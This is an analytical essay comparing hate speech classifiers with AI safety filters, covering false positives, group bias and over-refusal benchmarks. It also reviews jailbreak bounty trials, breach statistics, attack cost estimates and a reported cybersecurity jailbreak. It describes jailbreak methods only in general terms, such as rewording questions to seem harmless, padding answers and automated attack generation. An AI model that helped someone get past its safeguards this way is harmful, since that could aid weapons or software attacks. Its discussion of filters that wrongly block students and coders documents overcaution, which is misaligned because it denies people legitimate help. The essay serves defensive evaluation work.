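In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested policy-reading models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They split Bluesky's policy into three parts: short definitions of each label, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detail roughly halved the flagging and improved F1 by up to 25%. Many false positives therefore came from missing instructions, which the owner could add without retraining the models.

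Models could also learn the policy from past decisions, much as some legal systems rely on precedent. The best version of this method did about as well as written rules, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60 for Gemini 3.5. However, it cost roughly three times as much and took roughly three times as long.

A detailed policy still leaves room for interpretation. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed when given the same policy. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Neither model had misread the policy, which supported both positions. Human moderators disagree in the same way.

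Filters trained on one policy may be hard to adapt to another. Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. A website that has trained a classifier against many rounds of attacks under one policy may face the same difficulty when the policy changes.

Models that read a written policy also make it harder to limit false positives. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a reasoning model given such a policy, almost matched their trained filter at classifying requests, with an F1 of 88.5% compared with 88.8%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones, while the trained filter caught 78.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold removes many correct detections along with the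 mistakes.

### How attacks affect ordinary comments

After three rounds of attack and retraining, Dinan and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged more ordinary Wikipedia comments. Its precision on these comments fell from 85% to 71%, while its recall rose from 82% to 86%.

For every 1,000 offensive comments, the original classifier caught 815 and wrongly flagged about 141 acceptable ones. The retrained classifier caught 861 and wrongly flagged about 346. Retraining therefore gives the website 46 more correct detections and about 205 more mistakes, or between four and five wrongly flagged comments for each additional offensive comment caught.

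Precision fell in every round of training on attacks, from 85% to 79%, 73% and 71%. Extra training data alone did not cause this, since the comparison classifier, trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages, kept precision and recall at 82%. Some of the drop may come from the threshold, which Dinan and colleagues adjusted for each classifier to do well on the attack messages. A website could recover some precision by choosing a higher threshold for its own comments, but it would also miss more attacks.

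At first, Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers also flagged many harmless texts. The second classifier, trained on the first round of attacks, correctly classified 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first classifier had. Perspective had scored 90% on hateful texts and 48% on harmless ones. By the fourth round, the classifier reached 95% on hateful texts and 93% on harmless ones. HateCheck contains roughly 1,150 harmless texts, so false positives fell from about 380 with the second classifier to about 80.

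Contrast sets are the most likely reason. The first round of data had no contrast sets and was 65% hateful, so the classifier learned from it to flag more text. Later rounds included contrast sets and were evenly split between hateful and acceptable entries. Other changes may also have helped. For example, the list of weak points in the second round included 12 kinds of harmless text that classifiers often flag, such as quotations of hate, and HateCheck tests similar kinds.

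The two studies suggest that training on attacks need not increase false positives if the new data also include harmless texts that resemble the attacks. A team that collects only successful evasions is likely to lose precision, as Dinan and colleagues did. Anthropic's experience with harmless topics in its constitution also supports this conclusion.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic's published refusal rates fall dramatically from one filter to the next, but they measure different things.

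| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved filters, same constitution | about 1.74% | False positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved filters, chemical weapons only | +0.38 points | Increase over the model's own refusals, in 5,000 conversations |
| Earlier two-filter design, tested again in 2026 | 0.073% | Share of traffic refused |
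| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | Share of traffic flagged during one month |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but nobody could have used it as a product. Sharma and colleagues had set it to favour robustness over everything else. They then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. The 1.74% is the result after these changes, under the same constitution.

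The next figure, 0.38 points, covers a narrower set of forbidden topics and excludes refusals by the model itself. It also comes from a small sample of 5,000 conversations, of which 0.38% is 19, so another sample could easily have given 0.2 or 0.5.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own tests, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the earlier two-filter design to 0.05%. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% instead, which suggests a more than sevenfold reduction. The month of testing was a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored real traffic but did not block anyone.

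Anthropic also chose these refusal rates to some extent. For the 2026 filters, the researchers generally set thresholds so that about 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, would trigger a refusal. A low refusal rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of attacks the same filter stops. The final system had the best record against human attackers, so its low refusal rate did not make it less robust.

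### When harmful texts are very rare

A refusal rate of 0.05% can still consist almost entirely of mistakes. Suppose a hate speech classifier and a weapons filter both catch 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable ones. On the website, 2% of comments are hateful. On the chatbot, one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. All of these figures are invented. Out of a million texts each:

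| | Hate speech | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 20,000 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 18,000 | 9 |
| Acceptable texts | 980,000 | 999,990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,800 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 65% | 0.09% |

The general formula, with π for the share of harmful texts, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

When π is tiny, the share of blocks that are correct depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If the weapons filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of acceptable exchanges, it would make 500 mistakes for every 9 correct blocks. To match the website's 65%, it could make only about five mistakes in a million exchanges.

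The website wrongly flags about one comment for every two it flags correctly, and moderators can review them all. The weapons filter blocks about 1,100 innocent exchanges for each harmful one. Hardly anyone would accept that ratio to stop an insult, but it may be worth it if the harmful exchange could contribute to mass deaths, so low precision alone doesn't make a weapons filter bad. Its owner has to decide how many wrongly blocked users are acceptable to prevent one disaster, and then find a filter that stays below that number.

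The website example is close to what Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky. Of 1,000 random posts, 27 broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others, for a precision of 0.55. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged no posts in that sample but caught only 12% of the violations. All of these rates are uncertain because the sample had so few violations.

### Who gets blocked

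An overall refusal rate doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The guarded model refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic. If chemistry made up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, these extra blocks would add only 0.034 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. A company that tracked only that rate would hardly notice the increase, even though the filters would regularly block chemistry students.

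Errors by hate speech classifiers often harm the groups they should protect. According to earlier research that Vidgen and colleagues summarise, classifiers treat a group's name as a warning sign. They also tend to flag any use of a slur, including by members of the group who have reclaimed it and by people objecting to it. Contrast sets can directly correct the mistake about group names by including acceptable entries such as "It's wonderful having gay people round here".

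Bias against a dialect is harder to correct because it can start with the labels. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators were less likely to do so when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. If the people who check the attacks don't know a dialect, retraining can make the bias worse, because their mistaken labels become training data for the next classifier.

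#### Four commercial classifiers

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested whether commercial moderation services treat groups differently. They sent comments that mentioned one identity each to OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google's moderation service and Clarifai. Their main measure, demographic parity, is the gap between the share of comments flagged for two groups:

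$$\text{gap}=\bigl|P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{minority})-P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{majority})\bigr|$$

A gap of 0 means that the service flags comments mentioning either group equally often. For OpenAI's service, the gaps were 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. The gap for sexual orientation means that the flagging rates for comments that mention heterosexual people and those that mention other orientations differed by 13.2 percentage points. All four services had their largest gaps for sexual orientation, though Google's gaps were small in every category.

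Some gaps were larger for comments that mentioned two kinds of identity. Among comments about both gender and ethnicity, the ethnicity gap rose from 0.051 to 0.104, while the gender gap fell from 0.074 to 0.035. A service could look acceptable when each kind of identity is considered separately and still treat Black women, for example, quite differently from white men.

These gaps don't prove that the services made more mistakes about minorities. If comments about gay people in the dataset are abusive more often, an accurate classifier will flag more of them. Achara and Chhabra partly address this by separately comparing only the comments that express a negative attitude, but comparing false positive rates would be more direct. The comments mention these groups but weren't necessarily written by their members, so the results provide little evidence about who gets blocked for the way they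 write.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer but Google's service less fair. The OpenAI results come from an older version of its service, text-moderation-007, so they are evidence about a kind of failure, not about how well current products perform.

In another experiment, they had GPT-3.5 reword each comment while keeping roughly the same meaning. The share of comments flagged changed by 20 to 32 percentage points for OpenAI's service, depending on the dataset, and by 5 to 17 for the other three. All four stopped flagging "Are you really that ignorant?" once it became "Are you truly that uninformed?" Some of the changes were justified, because a manual check found that rewording had made 19 of 200 harmful comments harmless. But mostly the services flagged blunt insults and let polite ones through, so people who write bluntly get flagged more often than people who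 say similar things formally.

### Tests made of harmless text

Developers now use tests for needless refusals, and one of the best known, XSTest, grew out of hate speech research. Paul Röttger, who led the work on HateCheck, and colleagues published XSTest in 2023. It pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that a chatbot should refuse. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, and a model that refuses has reacted to the word "kill". HateCheck's harmless texts work the same way, using a slur or the name of a group in an acceptable sentence.

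XSTest was made for language models that refuse too much, but the same prompts can test a filter. OR-Bench, a larger collection from 2024, serves the same purpose. Sharma and colleagues used it to set their thresholds. They tried many combinations for the input and output filters and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on WildChat conversations with several messages;
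- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat prompts;
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench.

This makes the trade-off explicit, but a benchmark used for tuning is no longer an independent test. A low refusal rate on OR-Bench is expected if developers tuned the filter to achieve one. Ovalle and colleagues put OR-Bench prompts in their training data. This is a sensible way to teach a filter about harmless text, but the same prompts can't then be used to test it. They also report that many models now exceed an F1 of 95% on several public safety benchmarks, so these benchmarks can no longer distinguish good filters from better ones.

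General tests can also miss a problem that affects one profession. Sharma and colleagues' filters met all three limits but still flagged 26% of the GPQA chemistry questions. Experts wrote those questions to test what AI systems know, not to catch an overcautious filter.

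## Whether attackers keep the advantage

Filter owners and attackers are in an arms race, because retraining a filter gives attackers a reason to look for new attacks, which then give the owner a reason to retrain again.

In a cycling race between attackers and a filter, the time or money an attacker needs to find an attack that works on the current filter stays about the same. For example, when a website blocks one spelling of an insult, users switch to another that takes no longer to find. In an escalating race, the time or money needed rises with each retraining. Retraining Ziegler and colleagues' filter for injuries in stories, for example, roughly doubled the time attackers needed.

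Defenders can do well against improving attacks even if every filter can be beaten. If a successful attack costs the attacker C and is worth V to them, attacking makes sense only while C is less than V. Suppose a rival bakery would pay £500 for a secret cake recipe protected by a filter. It would attack a filter that costs £50 to beat but not one that costs £5,000, although it could beat both. Raising C therefore deters some attackers, but not those who value success at more than C.

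### The pessimist's argument

The case for expecting attackers to win goes like this:

1. Developers hardened hate speech classifiers against attacks, and people still evaded them.
2. Safety filters are the same kind of object, a trained classifier with a threshold.
3. So people will evade safety filters too.

People will almost certainly evade safety filters if "evade" means getting a harmful text through at least once, and filter makers accept this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. A more worrying claim is that people will evade the filters so easily and so often that the filters hardly matter. This follows from the evidence on hate speech classifiers only if those classifiers have stayed easy to evade and safety filters resemble them in everything that affects how much effort an attacker needs.

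### Evasion on websites

Laboratory results support the first premise. After four rounds of attack, annotators still fooled Vidgen and colleagues' classifier with more than a quarter of their entries, and the rate rose above 60% when they used emoji. Similarly, an update to Perspective, a live service, caught older misspellings but still missed the "love" attack.

Ordinary users also invent disguised spellings. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that encourage eating disorders in *#thyghgapp* (2016). After Instagram restricted searches for some of the communities' hashtags, users switched to misspelled versions, which became more elaborate over time. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Thai Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. Attacks made from these spellings fooled two standard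 language classifiers 83% and 91% of the time.

These studies show that evasion persists, but they provide less evidence about hardened classifiers. Instagram was restricting particular hashtags, which is closer to using a word list than to using a trained classifier. Le and colleagues also found that training a classifier on people's real misspellings made it better at recognising them. The more elaborate hashtags could even be a sign that users escalated because simple misspellings had stopped working, though a longer misspelling takes hardly any more effort to invent.

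Websites make evasion easy for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. Users can see immediately whether a post has appeared and, if it hasn't, try again without penalty. Once someone finds a spelling that gets past the classifier, everyone else can copy it.

### One post or many answers

Someone spreading hate succeeds if one post gets through. But building a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner may need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues argue that a language model gives such a person serious help only if it answers the great majority of their questions in specific detail, and if the answers are reliably correct, since a beginner can't check them.

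They illustrate this with a process of N steps that must all succeed. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If only detailed answers are useful and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the process is

$$P = p^N$$

where p is the chance of a detailed answer at each step. With p = 0.6 and ten steps, P is 0.6%. With p = 0.95, it is 60%. A filter that still lets through most individual answers could therefore prevent most complete attempts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that their filters might reduce the help available for long processes by several orders of magnitude, but they stress that the model is only an illustration.

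The assumption of independence favours the defender. If one universal jailbreak works on every question, the attacker gets all ten answers together, so multiplying the probabilities is wrong. Someone trained in chemistry may also need help with only three steps, which raises the chance of getting every answer to 0.6³, or 22%.

Some misuse needs only one answer, such as one that reveals a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a higher score to a technique that works on many tasks, partly because an attack may have several steps. But reviewers can also raise the score of a narrow technique because of a single output, such as a critical new software flaw. The fact that an attacker may need many answers, while hate speech needs only one post, therefore helps weapons filters more than cybersecurity filters.

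### Feedback, bans and identity checks

Someone attacking a chatbot also gets less useful feedback. A refusal shows that an attempt failed, but an answer about an unfamiliar chemical process doesn't show whether the process works.

The chatbot's owner also has a record of failed attempts. If an attacker needs 5,000 blocked attempts to find a jailbreak, and the owner closes each account after 50, the attacker needs 100 accounts. This defence works better when accounts are hard to replace. If each one requires a new phone number and payment card, the accounts may cost more than the rest of the attack. Hosseini and colleagues proposed much the same defence for comment sections in 2017.

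Identity checks could make replacement even harder, but they have limits. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Organisations are easier to check. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Some of the people a strict filter would wrongly block can then do their work another way, so the owner can make the public filter stricter. Attackers also have more reason to steal a verified account.

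Filter owners can also pay attackers. Anthropic's prizes for a jailbreak have been as high as $35,000, and the company now has a standing programme that takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable. A bounty gives people a legal way to profit from an attack and the owner a chance to repair the filter. It does nothing about attackers who want to use a jailbreak themselves, since reporting it would make it less useful to them.

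### Filters that anyone can remove

All these defences require the owner to control the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, summarised two years of its work in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report explains that users of open-weight models can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the training that makes the models refuse harmful requests.

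In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's results, Davies says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker who fails against one chatbot can also try another company's. So a very good filter on one model may send attackers to a less protected one, and it protects the public only to the extent that its model can do something the alternatives can't.

A website faces a milder version of this problem when banned users move to another site, because they lose their old audience, which is often the one they wanted to reach. Someone looking for instructions loses nothing by getting them from a different model.

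### The trial with 183 attackers

In a trial published in 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested whether persistent people could find a universal jailbreak for their prototype. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked at least three of them. The group included university professors, experienced red teamers and newcomers.

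The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000 per report. To grade the attackers' answers, the researchers first collected answers from a model without safety training. A language model turned these into a list of expected points for each question. An attacker's answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safety training.

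The researchers estimated the attackers' total hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours the attackers reported. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The published headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the lower end of that range. The researchers warn that attackers may have overstated their hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no attacker answered more than six across all their reports. At the half-detail standard, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

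The trial gave attackers some help that a real attacker without expert knowledge would not have. They received a description of the system, and for most of the trial they could learn which of their answers had passed and then resubmit once.

The programme also favoured the filter in other ways. The prototype had a 44% refusal rate, which made it far stricter than a usable product. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for skilled security work. Attackers also had no financial reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail the model would give without the filter.

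Many of the attackers' best results probably overstate the danger. Successful attackers reworded questions to seem harmless, but they also got the model to write answers so long that the length itself earned points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers had found the weakest part of the system, which was the grading. That is good news about the filters, but it leaves more doubt about how they would perform against someone who wanted a working weapon rather than points.

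### Serious breaches per query

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems by their number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. The attackers put different amounts of work into each system, so the researchers divided each system's count by its number of queries. The intervals in the last column are calculated from their counts.

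| System | Serious breaches | Queries | Breaches per million | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–21 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

A count of one tells us little about the underlying rate, because luck could easily have made it zero or three. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the range of plausible expected counts. For one observed breach, the lower limit λ_L and the upper limit λ_U satisfy

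$$1-e^{-\lambda_L}=0.025,\qquad e^{-\lambda_U}(1+\lambda_U)=0.025$$

The lower limit is the expected number of breaches that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more, which is 0.025. The upper limit is the expected number that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none, which is 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives about 0.1 to 28 breaches per million queries. For the oldest system, the same method gives 6.9 to 22.2 expected breaches, or 10 to 32 per million queries.

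The point estimates suggest that the final system is almost four times as robust as the oldest one, but the ranges overlap widely. A direct comparison is more informative. The two systems had 14 breaches between them, only one of which was in the final system, which received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally easy to breach, each breach would have had a 22% chance of occurring in the final system, and one or none of the 14 would have occurred there about 15% of the time. So these counts alone don't rule out that the final system was no better.

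The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the oldest system, the chance of their having 8 or fewer of the 21 breaches would be about 4.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats breaches as independent, while one talented attacker can find several related ones. The result supports the general move to exchange classifiers more strongly than it supports any particular version.

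The test also changed. For the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed attackers the old ones with their grading lists, which should have made attacks easier. It raised the top prize but paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The smaller partial payments may have discouraged people from submitting an attack that answered six, which would still have counted as a serious breach. The filters also guarded different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest filters to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the newest, though the researchers think the filter matters much more than the model.

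Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort. The final trial's 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two attempts a minute, so some attackers probably used scripts. A script that sends thousands of nearly identical prompts lowers the breach rate without making the filter any better.

The times attackers took to find breaches don't show a steady rise in difficulty from one system to the next. Four of the 13 breaches of the oldest system worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find these four. Breaches of the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the single breach of the final system took 30. But these times include only attackers who succeeded, and the rest of the 1,736 hours in the final trial produced no serious breach.

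Prize programmes also miss some of the strongest attackers. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote, however, that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, researchers at AISI reported an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

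### Minutes, hours and dollars

AISI measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In two tests on biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, which was released six months later. They beat the first with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

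The fortyfold increase in half a year compares only two systems, and the improvement is uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Some companies' recent models could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Later figures come from FAR.AI, a research non-profit that estimates the price of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that combines parts of known jailbreaks into prompts. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand of these prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

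| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 |

FAR.AI tested all of each model's safeguards together, so the table doesn't isolate the filters' effect. The prices assume a low-effort attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Still, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models in July 2026, so its results compare the companies better than their own reports do.

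### What counts as a jailbreak

Anthropic's own reports on Fable are encouraging but hard to compare. SC Media gives figures from the June 2026 system card, which describes the company's tests of the model. In a public bounty programme, attackers made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

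Zero in 100,000 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. In 695,000 queries, attackers found four breaches of Anthropic's oldest filters that worked on every question. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce 0.58 such breaches on average, and none about 56% of the time. The two tests had different subjects and rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a system no better than the old one could easily have achieved the same result.

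Three days after Fable's release, the US government restricted it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic considers the case minor because several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also says the requests fell within a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution.

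Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The new classifier also wrongly blocks more routine coding requests than before. If every repair works this way, each one will make attacks harder but also wrongly block more users.

Another dispute that month concerned a researcher who had publicised a way to get past Fable's refusals. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because the separate classifiers still worked. The distinction is fair for someone studying filters, but it also shows that a count of jailbreaks depends heavily on who defines the word.

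The draft severity scale is meant to reduce such disputes. It has five levels, from informational to critical, based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. In its system card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same there as in the draft scale, this doesn't rule out a jailbreak one level lower. The new filters had fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch but were still more likely to block a request than those on Anthropic's Opus 5.

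### Defenders and sceptics

Defenders can argue that a safety filter doesn't have to be unbeatable, because a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours is beyond many people who would have spent 10 minutes on it. The improvement also seems to come from investment that other companies could make. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its robustness (R² = 0.097, or about a tenth of the variation). FAR.AI found that every weakness it exploited belonged to a known class with an existing defence.

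Sceptics can reply that seven hours is one working day. At $200 an hour, an expert's time would cost $1,400, which a criminal group or a government could easily afford. Automation may lower the cost. During the Fable suspension, the programmer Simon Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever fully dealt with the class of automated attacks published in 2023.

Finding a jailbreak also takes longer than using one. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. New spellings spread on a website in the same way. But a widely shared jailbreak is easier for the filter's owner to find, and researchers have shown that a filter can learn to block a known technique from very few examples. Attackers who keep a jailbreak secret can use it for longer, but they have to do all the work themselves.

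Attackers and defenders therefore both have reason to care how long a working jailbreak survives, as well as how long it takes to find. AISI's times and FAR.AI's prices measure only what it takes to find one.

Even an unbeatable filter would restrict access to a particular capability only for a limited time, because open-weight models eventually catch up with closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the cybersecurity capabilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. It calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, developers could use those months to find and repair software flaws before attackers can look for them with an unfiltered model.
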